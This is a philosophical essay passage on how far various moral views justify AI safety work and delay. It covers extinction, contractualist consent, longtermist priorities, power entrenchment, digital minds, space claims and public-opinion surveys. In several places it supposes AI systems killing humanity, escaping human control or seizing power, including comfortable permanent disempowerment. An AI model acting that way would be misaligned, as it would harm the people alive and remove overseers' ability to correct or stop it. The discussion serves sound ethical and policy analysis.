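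On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths and suffering it involves, so the two catastrophes are equally bad if people suffer equally in both worlds. On a further-loss view, the catastrophe in World B is worse because the end of humanity is a loss in itself. Parfit and Bostrom think this extra loss is enormous, since it includes all the good lives that would have followed. But someone with a further-loss view can also think the extra loss is moderate, or that it is a loss of something other than lives, such as music or science.

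A third group, pro-extinctionists, think the world would be better without people, usually because of human suffering or the harm we do to other species. Nearly all of them condemn killing anyone to bring that about.

The table shows how these views judge three ways in which a superintelligence could end humanity.

| What the AI does | Equivalence views | Further-loss views | Pro-extinctionist views |
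|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone with drones or engineered viruses | The worst possible catastrophe, because it kills the most people | Worse still, because humanity is gone | The killing is very bad, but the empty world is an improvement |
| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Very bad, if death harms the person who dies | Very bad, even if death harms nobody | Most condemn the killing, but the empty world is an improvement |
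| Convinces everyone, by good arguments, to stop having children | Not bad, if nobody suffers | A terrible loss | Very good |

The first row is closest to what people in AI safety fear, and on all three views what the AI does in that case is wrong. An equivalence view therefore supports the same conclusion as Ruth's arithmetic, that we should do some safety work, and probably much more than we do now. On that view, people should give up as much as preventing eight billion deaths is worth. Whether AI safety is the best cause still depends on how much it costs to save a life, and anyone who proposes a long delay still has to justify the deaths of people who might have lived if AI had come sooner.

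An equivalence view can count more than the deaths, though. People in trouble often comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. If it were, and they knew it, their last months might be much worse than those of people who die in an ordinary disaster. Mary Shelley described this kind of despair in her 1826 novel *The Last Man*. (An AI that killed everyone without warning would spare them that.)

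The last row is harder to explain on an equivalence view. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Narveson denied that we have any duty to keep humanity going, and an equivalence theorist can add that people who freely choose not to have children harm nobody. She can also object to the misery of the last generation, who would grow old with nobody younger to run the farms and hospitals. David Benatar, a pro-extinctionist, thinks this misery might justify having a few more children so that humanity could die out gradually. But Samir would still object if robots looked after the last generation perfectly, whereas an equivalence theorist would have no objection left.

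### What we value now

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Although this wouldn't shorten their own lives, Scheffler expects that most of them would be appalled, and that many would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher whose work needs another fifty years would have little reason to continue. People might also care less about things without a distant goal, such as writing songs or keeping up a family tradition.

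His explanation is that valuing something usually includes wanting it to last. Someone who loves dancing, jokes and close friendships wants these things to continue after her death, and all of them need people. They don't need trillions of people, since a few million could sustain them.

Extinction can damage our lives in this way even if we don't know it is coming, although an AI that attacked without warning would leave the cancer researcher enthusiastic until her last day. In Scheffler's scenario, readers die before the Earth is destroyed, so what troubles them can't be an experience they expect to have. They want the things they love to continue, just as a parent who makes a will wants her children to receive the money, not just to believe they'll receive it.

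This gives Samir a reason to do safety work and to want more of it, even if he expects to die before any catastrophe. It also limits what he should give up, because a society that closed its theatres and universities to pay for AI safety would destroy much of what it wanted to protect. It doesn't help much in choosing between AI safety and malaria nets. It makes a long delay in building superintelligence easier to accept, since people can sing and dance without it, but some people would still die waiting for a cure.

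The argument is strongest for catastrophes in the next few generations. Humanity will die out eventually, but that doesn't make preventing these catastrophes pointless, just as hardly anyone considers it a reason to abandon cancer research.

### Humanity for its own sake

The philosopher Johann Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He compares it to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Responding properly to something with this kind of value includes being disposed to make sure it survives.

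Frick contrasts this with the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. Someone can want the Welsh language to survive without wanting as many people as possible to speak it. In the same way, Samir can want humanity to survive without thinking that a galaxy full of people would be better than one inhabited planet. He can also still believe that the unborn lose nothing.

On this view alone, little would be lost in a fifty-year halt to AI, because humanity would go on even though many people would die during it. The halt would be justified as long as it lowered the total risk of extinction, so if safe AI would end the other dangers, Samir has to weigh those dangers as Ana does. But he will also care about the people who die waiting, and Frick's argument doesn't show how to weigh their lives against humanity's survival. Someone can value a great painting for its own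 sake and still refuse to let a museum guard die to save it.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, uses this gap to object to views including those of Frick and Scheffler, who argued in a later book that we have reasons, independent of anyone's attachments, to continue the chain of generations. Frick and Scheffler both want humanity to flourish, and neither thinks it should continue if everyone's life will be miserable. Fanciullo asks how good lives would have to be for them to think humanity should continue.

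His argument works with any number of future people, so imagine ten billion. Half have lives barely worth living, and half have lives that are just slightly too bad to be worth living. The good and the bad cancel out. If humanity has value of its own, this future is better than extinction. Now make one of the good lives slightly bad. There are two possibilities:

- Extinction is now at least as good. In that case, the special value of humanity made a difference only when the good and bad lives balanced exactly, and it hardly seems worth mentioning.
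- Humanity's survival is still better. In that case, we can keep making good lives bad until extinction is no longer worse, but nothing tells us whether that happens after a hundred lives or a billion.

A defender might say that the two outcomes are too different to compare exactly, as we might say of Bach's genius and Einstein's. Fanciullo answers that at some point the future must still become clearly worse than extinction, and any choice of that point looks arbitrary. He prefers the view that humanity's future is exactly as good as the lives in it.

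But many other values raise the same difficulty. Nobody can say how many headaches it would be worth suffering to save a cathedral, yet most people think the cathedral is worth something. Fanciullo's own view gives exact answers only by adding up well-being, which brings back the repugnant conclusion. His objection matters less when the choice is between extinction and a reasonably good future, because the value of humanity and the value of its members' lives then both favour survival. It matters more if the alternative to extinction is survival under a cruel AI or a dictator.

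So Frick's argument supports some safety work, and probably more than we do now. It can't show whether AI safety is the best cause or how many years of delay would be too many, because both questions depend on the weight that Fanciullo says is missing.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns raises a different problem in *‘Humanity’*. Most people who talk about humanity seem to mean something more than all the humans now alive. They treat it almost like a company, which exists independently of its staff. Frick leaves open what would count as humanity surviving. The answer could matter a great deal for AI. If machines inherited our science and stories and kept adding to them, some people would say that humanity had survived and others that it had ended.

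### Ord's other reasons

Ord thinks the future is the main reason to prevent existential catastrophes. But the EA Forum entry *ethics of existential risk* notes that *The Precipice* also gives reasons based on the present, the past, the virtues of civilisation and our possible significance in the universe.

The argument from the past is that earlier generations began projects no single generation could finish, such as ending war, building a just world and understanding the universe. We have benefited from their work, and we owe it to our children to pass it on. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that people in the past made grave sacrifices for the long-term future of our species, and that we would wrong them by letting the species die out.

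However, many of those sacrifices have already achieved their purpose. The people who eradicated smallpox saved millions of lives, and that would still be true if humanity died out tomorrow. The debt is more convincing for unfinished work. Someone who spent forty years on a theory, knowing that only her successors could test it, would have a reason to mind if there were none. Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who thought humanity's adventure worth continuing, eventually treated this as his own preference, not a principle others had to accept. Samir may share the preference, but it is a weak basis for taxing people who don't.

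Even if we owe a debt to past generations, it supports only a moderate effort. Our ancestors wanted their descendants, including us, to live well. Ord denied in his exchange with Shulman and Thornley that caring about future generations requires vast sacrifices today, and he could say the same about past ones. A debt to the past can support some safety work, perhaps more than we do now, and a delay of several decades seems short beside projects that have lasted for thousands of years. But the debt gives a donor no way to compare AI safety with malaria nets, which also continue an old project.

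### Can a civilisation be prudent?

Ord's argument from virtue treats humanity as a single agent, like a teenager whose powers have grown faster than their judgement. Humanity lacks prudence if it risks its whole future for a small gain in speed, and lacks patience if it can't wait for safety tests to finish. He says we could give these virtues fundamental moral importance or just use them to diagnose what is going wrong.

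In a race like the one Jones describes between AI companies, humanity as a whole can behave recklessly even if no individual is reckless. This is hard to see by looking at one company at a time.

It isn't obvious that humanity can have a character at all. *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (Sandberg, 2025) discusses an account on which a group has a virtue only if its members commit themselves to a good end because it is good, and reliably achieve it. A market can make a whole country richer, but it isn't generous on this account because none of the traders is trying to do that. But a naval crew can navigate in ways no single sailor could, and an institution's procedures can keep it careful even as its staff change. Another account requires only that the group be disposed to behave as a virtuous agent would.

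Sandberg concludes that a civilisation could in principle have virtues, though he allows that humanity may not yet be coordinated enough to count as a single civilisation. His conclusion is enough to support Ord's more modest use of the idea. If humanity has no settled way to stop a dangerous project, it makes sense to create one, whether or not we call the result prudence.

The argument therefore supports more safety work, especially on treaties, inspections and shared rules for testing. It could also support a delay, since patience is one of the virtues on its list. But a civilisation that let sick people die during a fifty-year delay to remove a tiny risk would lack compassion, so the list doesn't settle how long to wait or how much to spend. It also doesn't rank AI safety above helping the poor, which a compassionate civilisation would do too.

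### An empty universe

Humans may be the only beings in the universe that can tell right from wrong. If so, our extinction might mean that nobody could ever again act for a moral reason. Ord counts this possible cosmic significance as another reason to protect humanity. The philosopher Hans Jonas similarly called human beings "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world".

How much this argument requires of us depends on why moral agents are significant. If the reason is all the good they could do across billions of galaxies, the argument is the same as Ana's. If their existence alone is enough, a small population on one planet would do. This second version supports safety work and could support a long delay, as long as the delay makes extinction less likely. It leaves open how much suffering we should accept to keep moral agents in the universe.

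Our record as moral agents is also poor. Mogensen discusses the argument that we treat so many animals so badly, and seem so likely to continue, that we should take seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable. He adds that this may be a bad sign for how we would treat digital minds. Someone who believes in our significance can reply that only a being that understands right and wrong can recognise cruelty and stop it. That is a reason to give humanity more time, but only if we use it to improve. It also suggests that we should work on the treatment of digital minds as well as on preventing extinction.

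Religious believers can reach a similar conclusion without asking whether we are alone. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener argues from assumptions in the work of Thomas Aquinas that many Christians today have reason to reduce the risk of extinction. He thinks the case is clearest when humanity directly causes its own extinction and has not first been replaced by a non-human intelligence. An extinction caused by a machine that then took our place would raise further questions.

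### A risk nobody agreed to

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would allow it. A contractualist considers what each person could complain about and compares those complaints one at a time, so small complaints from many people can't add up to outweigh a large one.

Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent many people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, bring pain or early death to existing people, and cause them distress. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. On this view, a person who never exists has no complaint, and the loss of civilisation matters only through its effects on particular people. Extinction would therefore not be wrong if it had no bad effects on anyone against their will.

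Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in contractualism rules out a claim to be brought into existence. They draw on Parfit's work to question Finneron-Burns and Frick's shared assumption that nonexistence can't harm a merely possible person. Finneron-Burns could answer that we would then have to justify ourselves to people who will never exist. Even if she is wrong, Beard and Kaczmarek's argument doesn't automatically restore the astronomical stakes, because contractualism wouldn't add together the claims that trillions of possible people might each have.

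The complaint that matters most for AI comes from people who already exist. Suppose a company in California releases a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone. A farmer in Malawi never agreed to this, but it exposes him to the same risk of death as driving five million miles. He can complain about that risk even if the release goes well, just as a pedestrian can complain about a drunk driver who narrowly misses him.

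The company might answer that the farmer could also gain a great deal, including cures for diseases that might otherwise kill him. Benefits do answer some such complaints. Cars endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also rely on ambulances and deliveries, and the law requires drivers to have licences and working brakes. The farmer's case is different if he may never be able to afford the cures, or if the company could have offered the same benefits more safely. If another year of tests would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, he can fairly ask why the company didn't wait.

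A large benefit doesn't replace consent. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs him, even though the operation may well lengthen his life. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, but that result doesn't justify imposing the risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

Contractualists can argue that a principle fails if someone could *reasonably* reject it. This test doesn't require the actual consent of eight billion people, which nobody could collect, or give each of them a veto, which would prevent us from building even airports. A person who rejected every principle that exposed him to any risk would impose huge burdens on everyone else. It would be much more reasonable to reject a principle that let a private company take a 1% risk with everyone's life without independent tests or any public decision.

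Ruth's mother has a complaint too. She has a 5% chance of dying during the extra year of tests, and if AI could have restored her youth, she might lose centuries of life by waiting. If we compare only what each person stands to lose, her complaint could be stronger than that of a healthy 20-year-old, whose risk of death rises by one percentage point if the company doesn't wait. The usual contractualist reply is that exposing someone to a risk of being killed is harder to justify than failing to save them. This distinction matters more in contractualism than in a calculation of life expectancy, because contractualism is about what we can justify to each other.

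Small risks are also a problem for contractualism. A one-in-a-million chance that AI kills everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, but each person can complain only about their own one-in-a-million risk, and that complaint is no stronger than one about a 500-mile drive. A contractualist who refuses to add the complaints together may therefore require very little effort to prevent the catastrophe. This problem doesn't arise if the risk is 1% or 10%, because every individual then has a serious complaint.

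At those levels, contractualism strongly supports safety work, and more of it than we do now. It places the duty mainly on the companies that create the risk and on the governments that could stop them. They should bear the cost of testing and give up profit and speed before asking anyone else to accept danger. A donor who gives to malaria nets instead wrongs nobody, so contractualism doesn't show that AI safety is the best cause. Contractualism supports delaying a release while tests are making the system much safer. A fifty-year halt is harder to justify, because perhaps half of the people alive today would die before it ended, and some of them could reasonably object.

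## Which AI safety work depends on counting future people

An engineer who tests whether a model will help someone make a virus is protecting people alive now as well as those who might come after them, so she can justify her job to someone who cares only about the next few decades. A lawyer who drafts rules for claiming other star systems, in case AI makes it possible to reach them, can also say the work is meant to make AI turn out well, but it does almost nothing for anyone alive and can't be justified on the same grounds.

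### Takeovers that kill

If an AI seized power by force, it could kill Ruth's children and end the future that Ana cares about. Both women therefore support testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring agents and finding ways to control systems that might resist. Ruth needs only to believe that a takeover would kill people, but Ana must also answer Barnett's point that the AIs might build a civilisation as good as ours.

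*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the long-run effects of AI, argues that other kinds of extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty either. If most other mammals survived, the essay gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, it gives a roughly 50% chance that aliens would settle the region instead. If these replacements would be as good as we would, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than longtermists usually assume.

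A 75% cut makes little difference to an astronomical number. The cut is a bigger problem for longtermists who say that extinction is the only event whose distant effects we can predict. If we can't tell which civilisations will be better a million years from now, we can't say that an AI takeover would make the far future worse. These longtermists would have to oppose a takeover for Ruth's reason, that it would kill people.

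### The last part of the risk

Suppose safety work goes so well that AI has only a 1% chance of killing everyone. Reducing that to 0.1% would save an expected 72 million of the eight billion people alive today. The table shows the most each further tenfold cut could cost while still doing more good per dollar than a charity that saves a life for $5,000. The last column uses Greaves and MacAskill's most restrictive estimate of the number of future people, 10¹⁴.

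| Cut in risk | Expected lives saved among people alive today | Most it could cost, counting only them | Most it could cost, counting 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 72 million | $360 billion | $4,500 trillion |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 7.2 million | $36 billion | $450 trillion |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 720,000 | $3.6 billion | $45 trillion |
| 0.001% to 0.0001% | 72,000 | $360 million | $4.5 trillion |

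If every tenfold cut cost $20 billion, Ruth would want donors to pay for the first two and then switch to malaria. Her government would go further. At $14.2 million per American life, the third cut is worth about $420 billion to the United States and the fourth about $42 billion. Ana would pay for all four and two more after them. (The same difference explains why she would wait longer than Ruth before launching a superintelligence.)

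Ana's column assumes that humanity will last a million years once AI is safe. If other existential risks stayed at 6% per century, the third cut would be worth about $72 billion instead of $45 trillion. By then, she would probably have switched to working on another danger. For example, removing a tenth of Ord's 3% risk from engineered pandemics would improve humanity's chances of survival thirty times as much as eliminating a 0.01% risk from AI.

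Ana and Ruth disagree about when to stop, but neither would stop soon, because researchers such as Hubinger put the risk above 10%.

### Losing control in comfort

In one scenario, AI systems run every army, court and large company by 2060, and nobody can switch them off. They treat people kindly. People have pleasant houses, excellent medical care and no need to work, but they no longer decide anything important, and the AIs are filling the rest of the galaxy with chip factories.

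It is hard to find much wrong with this on a person-affecting view. The people on Earth live longer and better than they would have without AI, and those who might have lived elsewhere in the galaxy never exist, so they lose nothing. Ruth's daughter might still want a say in how she is governed, even if the AIs govern well, and if getting what we want is part of a good life, she has lost something. She might also have been even better off with safe AI under human control. These are real losses, but much smaller than being killed.

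Ana would think that nearly everything had been lost. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, humanity would have kept one ten-billionth of the future it might have had. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) puts permanent disempowerment in the same category as extinction.

In the EA Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, the Forethought researcher Fin Moorhouse contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which great futures stay recognisably human in their values, with the view that they must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. A longtermist who holds the second view might have few regrets if the AIs filled the galaxy with happy digital minds instead of factories.

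This disagreement affects today's research less than one might expect. Nobody can know in advance whether an AI that escaped human control would be kind, so Ruth has to guard against every escape. She and Ana would disagree if a country were considering handing permanent control of its government to an AI that experts were confident would never hurt anyone. Ruth might agree for the sake of better hospitals, but Ana would first want to know what the AI planned to do with other star systems.

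### Entrenching power or values

A small group that used AI to seize a country would harm people from its first day in power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests ways to make such a takeover harder, such as spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the strongest AI available to many parties.

They think this work is urgent because AI could soon speed up research enormously. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI's research capacity is on course to grow at least 25-fold a year, so soon after it matched human research effort, the world could see a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Political decisions would have to speed up too, as if the 13-day Cuban missile crisis had lasted only 31 hours.

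MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with the many people who expect that if we can build a superintelligence that does what we want, it will solve our other problems. They argue that some problems will arrive before it does, and that others have solutions that work only if we start early. For example, rival countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

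Temporary power could become permanent in stages. A Forethought essay describes a world government that secures its position for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. AI would remove some of the usual obstacles. In the essay's hypothetical example, Stalin replaces the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator who could design citizens to want to obey might not need police.

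If such a regime ruled ten billion people per century for a million years, fewer than one in 10,000 of its subjects would be people alive today. Most of the loss would therefore fall on people not yet born, but Ruth still has a strong reason to prevent the regime, since her children could live under it for the rest of their lives.

Her reasons are much weaker when the danger is that a society will lock in its values too early. Suppose a popular government trains the AIs that enforce its laws never to let certain moral rules change. Most citizens agree with the rules and like the stability. A government that did this in 1700 might have made slavery permanent, and we may be making moral mistakes of our own that we can't see. But apart from the victims, people who share a mistake have little reason to put resources into correcting it. Work on keeping values open to change, such as training AIs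 to help people question their moral beliefs, therefore depends much more on counting future people.

Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that longtermism is "rarely a crux" when he chooses between Forethought's topics, because these topics could matter enormously within our lifetimes. This is convincing for work on coups but less so for work on values. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which introduces the Better Futures essays, MacAskill says that people have little desire to stop their descendants from making subtle moral mistakes thousands of years from now. He treats this as a reason for longtermists to work on the problem.

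### Suffering and digital minds

Some people in AI safety worry most about futures with astronomical amounts of suffering, which they call s-risks. The victims might be digital minds. The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so one contributor to the discussion under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* expects digital beings to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one in our solar system alone. If companies created them to work and didn't care how they felt, a great many could be miserable.

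Someone who counts only people alive today has no reason to prevent s-risks. An asymmetric person-affecting view counts future misery but not future happiness, so it gives a very strong reason to prevent them. The case for preventing s-risks therefore depends on counting future minds, but not on the argument from astronomical waste.

If the first digital minds appear in the next few decades, Ruth could consider their interests too, as she might consider those of chickens born in that time. She might support research on which programs can suffer, and rules against running a program that seems to be in distress. But some protections could harm her own children. Another contributor to the same discussion warned that digital beings with rights would vastly outnumber people and effectively take power from them.

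In a separate *Discussion Thread* about whether to focus on preventing extinction, one participant thought the future would probably be good but was more sure that making it better would be valuable. The participant suggested research on digital minds, and on political processes for dealing with them, as promising ways to improve the future.

### Claims in space

Ruth has an ordinary reason to care about rules for the space around Earth. On a podcast, Forethought discussed why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country might use that lead to keep its rivals out. Countries that depend on satellites to detect an attack could find this threatening within years.

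Other star systems matter much less to people alive today. Forethought suggests that a star system might be far easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever claimed it first could keep it indefinitely. Under a rule of finders keepers, the stars would go to whoever was most powerful when the first spacecraft left, and in an auction, to whoever was richest. Forethought thinks the first spacecraft could leave surprisingly soon after AI speeds up technology, since sending small ones to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output.

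Still, Ruth's grandchildren would gain very little from owning a star a thousand light years away, so near-term interests would justify almost none of this work. Even Moorhouse, who thinks space deserves more research, doesn't expect binding treaties to hold and wouldn't make space the next big cause. The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also objects that a treaty signed now could be worse than one that superintelligent AI would help us write later.

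### Better futures or safer ones

Keeping values open, protecting digital minds and dividing up space fairly would all improve the future we get if we avoid catastrophe. MacAskill calls this Flourishing, and calls avoiding catastrophe Surviving. In his model, the value of the future is the chance that we survive this century multiplied by how good the future would be if we did, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve.

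He illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future 10% as good as it could be, and says these numbers are close to his own views. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add a 20% chance of a future worth 10%, which is 2% of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible would raise its value from 10% to 100% in the 80% of cases where we survive, which adds 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the future's value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

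The 10% can sound bleaker than it is. MacAskill thinks many medieval Europeans would see today's rich countries as something like Cockaigne, the land they dreamed of where food was plentiful and nobody grew old. Similarly, a future could seem perfect to us and still be only a small fraction as good as the best one. Ruth would be delighted with such a future. The missing 90% matters mainly to someone who cares about what the rest of the universe could contain.

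A commenter objected that high odds of survival are far too optimistic, given how hard it may be to align AI. But in this model, perfecting the future is worth more than eliminating the risk as long as the chance of survival is higher than the share of possible value we would get by surviving. With a 50% chance of survival, it would still be worth nine times as much. The argument would have a bigger problem if near-best futures were easy to reach, but *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues against that possibility.

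The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, as *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out. Suppose that 5% of the futures in which we survive are as bad as the best future is good, and the rest are 10% as good as the best. The average value falls from 10% to 4.5%, so preventing a catastrophe is worth less than half as much. If 10% of the futures are that bad, the average is slightly below zero, and survival does harm in expectation. MacAskill says he left such futures out to focus on making good futures better, and acknowledges that preventing them might be the top priority.

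He also argues that Flourishing is more neglected, because nearly everyone wants to stay alive. He says Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone. So a strong near-term case for preventing takeovers is part of his reason for longtermists to work on something else. But safety is a public good, and neither Americans nor their government has spent close to that much on it, so Ana still has plenty of survival work to fund.

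MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that a large problem can still be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to solve it. He claims only that Flourishing is about as high a priority as Surviving. In *jackva's quick takes*, the forum user jackva doubts that this comparison is very useful, since few projects predictably advance one and not the other. Preventing a violent AI takeover or a coup would advance both, but research on what digital minds need would do little to prevent extinction.

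### Will any of it last?

Longtermists often worry that the effects of improving society will fade over thousands of years, while extinction is permanent. Forethought replies that an improvement can matter as much as preventing extinction if events could easily have gone another way, the effect lasts for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and we can predict whether it makes the future better or worse.

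No known institution has lasted a million years. The essay's historical examples include the American Constitution, which has helped preserve liberal values for about 250 years, and a thirteenth-century crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, a Christian sect that had vanished from Europe by 1350. But 250 years is one four-thousandth of a million years, and history consists mostly of change.

The better evidence that institutions could last very long comes from why past ones changed. Leaders died, children disagreed with their parents, and rivals invaded or invented new weapons. An AI enforcing a constitution wouldn't age, and its owners could check later versions for drift against a stored exact copy of the original. This makes very long-lasting institutions plausible, but they would have to be extraordinarily stable. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each century would last only 10,000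 years on average.

Forethought estimates that about a third of the variance in how good the future will be will be settled this century, mostly by events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a judgement based on those mechanisms, not on measurements.

The third condition has the weakest support. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds the case for lasting effects surprisingly strong but sees no evidence that we can predict whether they will be good. For example, leaders who never died might cling to old prejudices, or they might learn from centuries of mistakes. This criticism applies much less to preventing dictatorship than to setting rules for owning distant stars, because the people most likely to seize absolute power are also more likely to be cruel. So Ruth already supports most of the work whose long-run effects are easiest to predict.

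| Kind of work | People alive today and born in the next few decades | Asymmetric person-affecting view | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing takeovers that kill | Strong support | Support for the sake of the living, but extinction would also prevent future misery | Strong support, unless the AIs' civilisation would be as good as ours |
| Removing the last part of the risk | Support until other causes save more lives | As for the living, with the same doubt about extinction | Support for much longer, if humanity would otherwise last |
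| Preventing a comfortable loss of control | Weak support, if people really would live well | Depends on whether the AIs would create suffering | Strong support, unless the AIs' civilisation would be as good as ours |
| Preventing coups and permanent dictatorship | Strong support | Strong support | Strong support, with most of the benefit later |
| Keeping values open to change | Weak support, except from those whom present values harm | Support if it prevents future cruelty | Strong support, if the effects last |
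| Preventing the suffering of digital minds | Some support, if minds created soon count | Very strong support | Strong support |
| Rules for launches and satellites | Some support | Little extra support | Some extra support, if early control of space lasts |
| Rules for claiming other star systems | Almost none | Support if they keep cruel groups from expanding | Potentially strong support, if the rules last and we can tell which are better |

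## What moves researchers, funders and the public

Ana, Ruth and Samir can each justify some of their team's work, but paying salaries and passing laws depends on what persuades other people. Psychologists, pollsters and campaigners have tried to measure this.

### How bad people think extinction is

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of Parfit's thought experiment about two nuclear wars on the British public. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in the expected order then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% to 100%. Only 23% chose the second, so most answered as if counting deaths.

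Other participants saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. A fourth said that if anyone survived, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the worse one.

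| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | Effective altruists who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | | |
| A very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

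People seem to concentrate on the victims. When the victims are zebras, or nobody dies, more people notice that something has ended for good. (The American result for sterility could be due to chance.)

The rise to 77% doesn't show that people accept Ana's argument, although it looks encouraging for her. Nobody told the participants how many people might live in the future, so they weren't responding to astronomical numbers. In the version with the happy future, participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which is closer to Samir's concern.

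In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, as the total view implies. The average answer was near the middle of the scale. People who said yes were slightly more likely to think extinction bad, with a correlation of 0.22 (1 would be a perfect match). Optimism about the future predicted views on extinction better, with a correlation of 0.51.

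Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people why extinction would be bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. Samir, Ana and Ruth could each claim one of these reasons. But someone can believe we have a duty to protect future generations without thinking it good to create more people.

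### A terrible outcome, but not the top priority

When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

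The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. But they thought the chance would have to be 30% and 40% respectively before preventing extinction should be the top priority. A 5% risk spread evenly over the century means roughly 200 million expected deaths among people alive today, so the public's ranking is hard to reconcile with Ruth's arithmetic as well as Ana's.

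Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, which made the scale of extinction more obvious. The median chance of extinction at which they would put preventing it first fell from 20% to 9.5%. But when they had to divide resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare, they gave extinction no more priority than the other half did.

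In another experiment, some of the 568 participants received a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value. Most understood it, and 85% solved at least two of the three practice problems. Yet the people who had the lesson gave extinction no higher priority than those who hadn't. They also thought extinction less likely, with a median estimate of 5%, compared with 12% among those who hadn't had the lesson.

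A longer lesson might have had more effect. The surveys also ran between 2022 and early 2024 and covered extinction in general, so they may not reflect what people now think about AI. Still, Bostrom and Nanda both ask readers to multiply a probability by a number of lives, and people who had just learned to do this didn't change what they wanted society to do.

### Names and messages

People may react to a name before they hear any argument. In one of three pilot studies for *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024), the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked about 2,100 American adults to rate ideas such as effective giving, existential risk reduction and longtermism. Some saw only each idea's name, some only a description, and some both. Longtermism did badly in all three cases, and was the idea people most often chose as their least favourite.

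In another pilot, about 1,200 British adults rated broad ideas and specific causes. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction scored highest, and longtermism scored lowest by a wide margin. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 70% of people would choose effective giving, the second-lowest item, over longtermism.

The wording of this comparison put longtermism at a disadvantage. In the American study, the description of longtermism referred to the future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" and didn't name a single danger, while the description of catastrophic risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. People may have preferred the concrete description to the abstract one, whatever they thought about future generations. Rethink Priorities warns that other wordings could do better and that its samples were too small to detect modest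 differences.

Intuition is a poor substitute for such tests. Before the results came out, people bet on six of the comparisons in online prediction markets, and the market forecasts were wrong on four of them. For example, bettors wrongly expected the British public to like effective giving more than AI safety.

People can like a cause without being willing to act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages about AI that would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, then showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk did worst.

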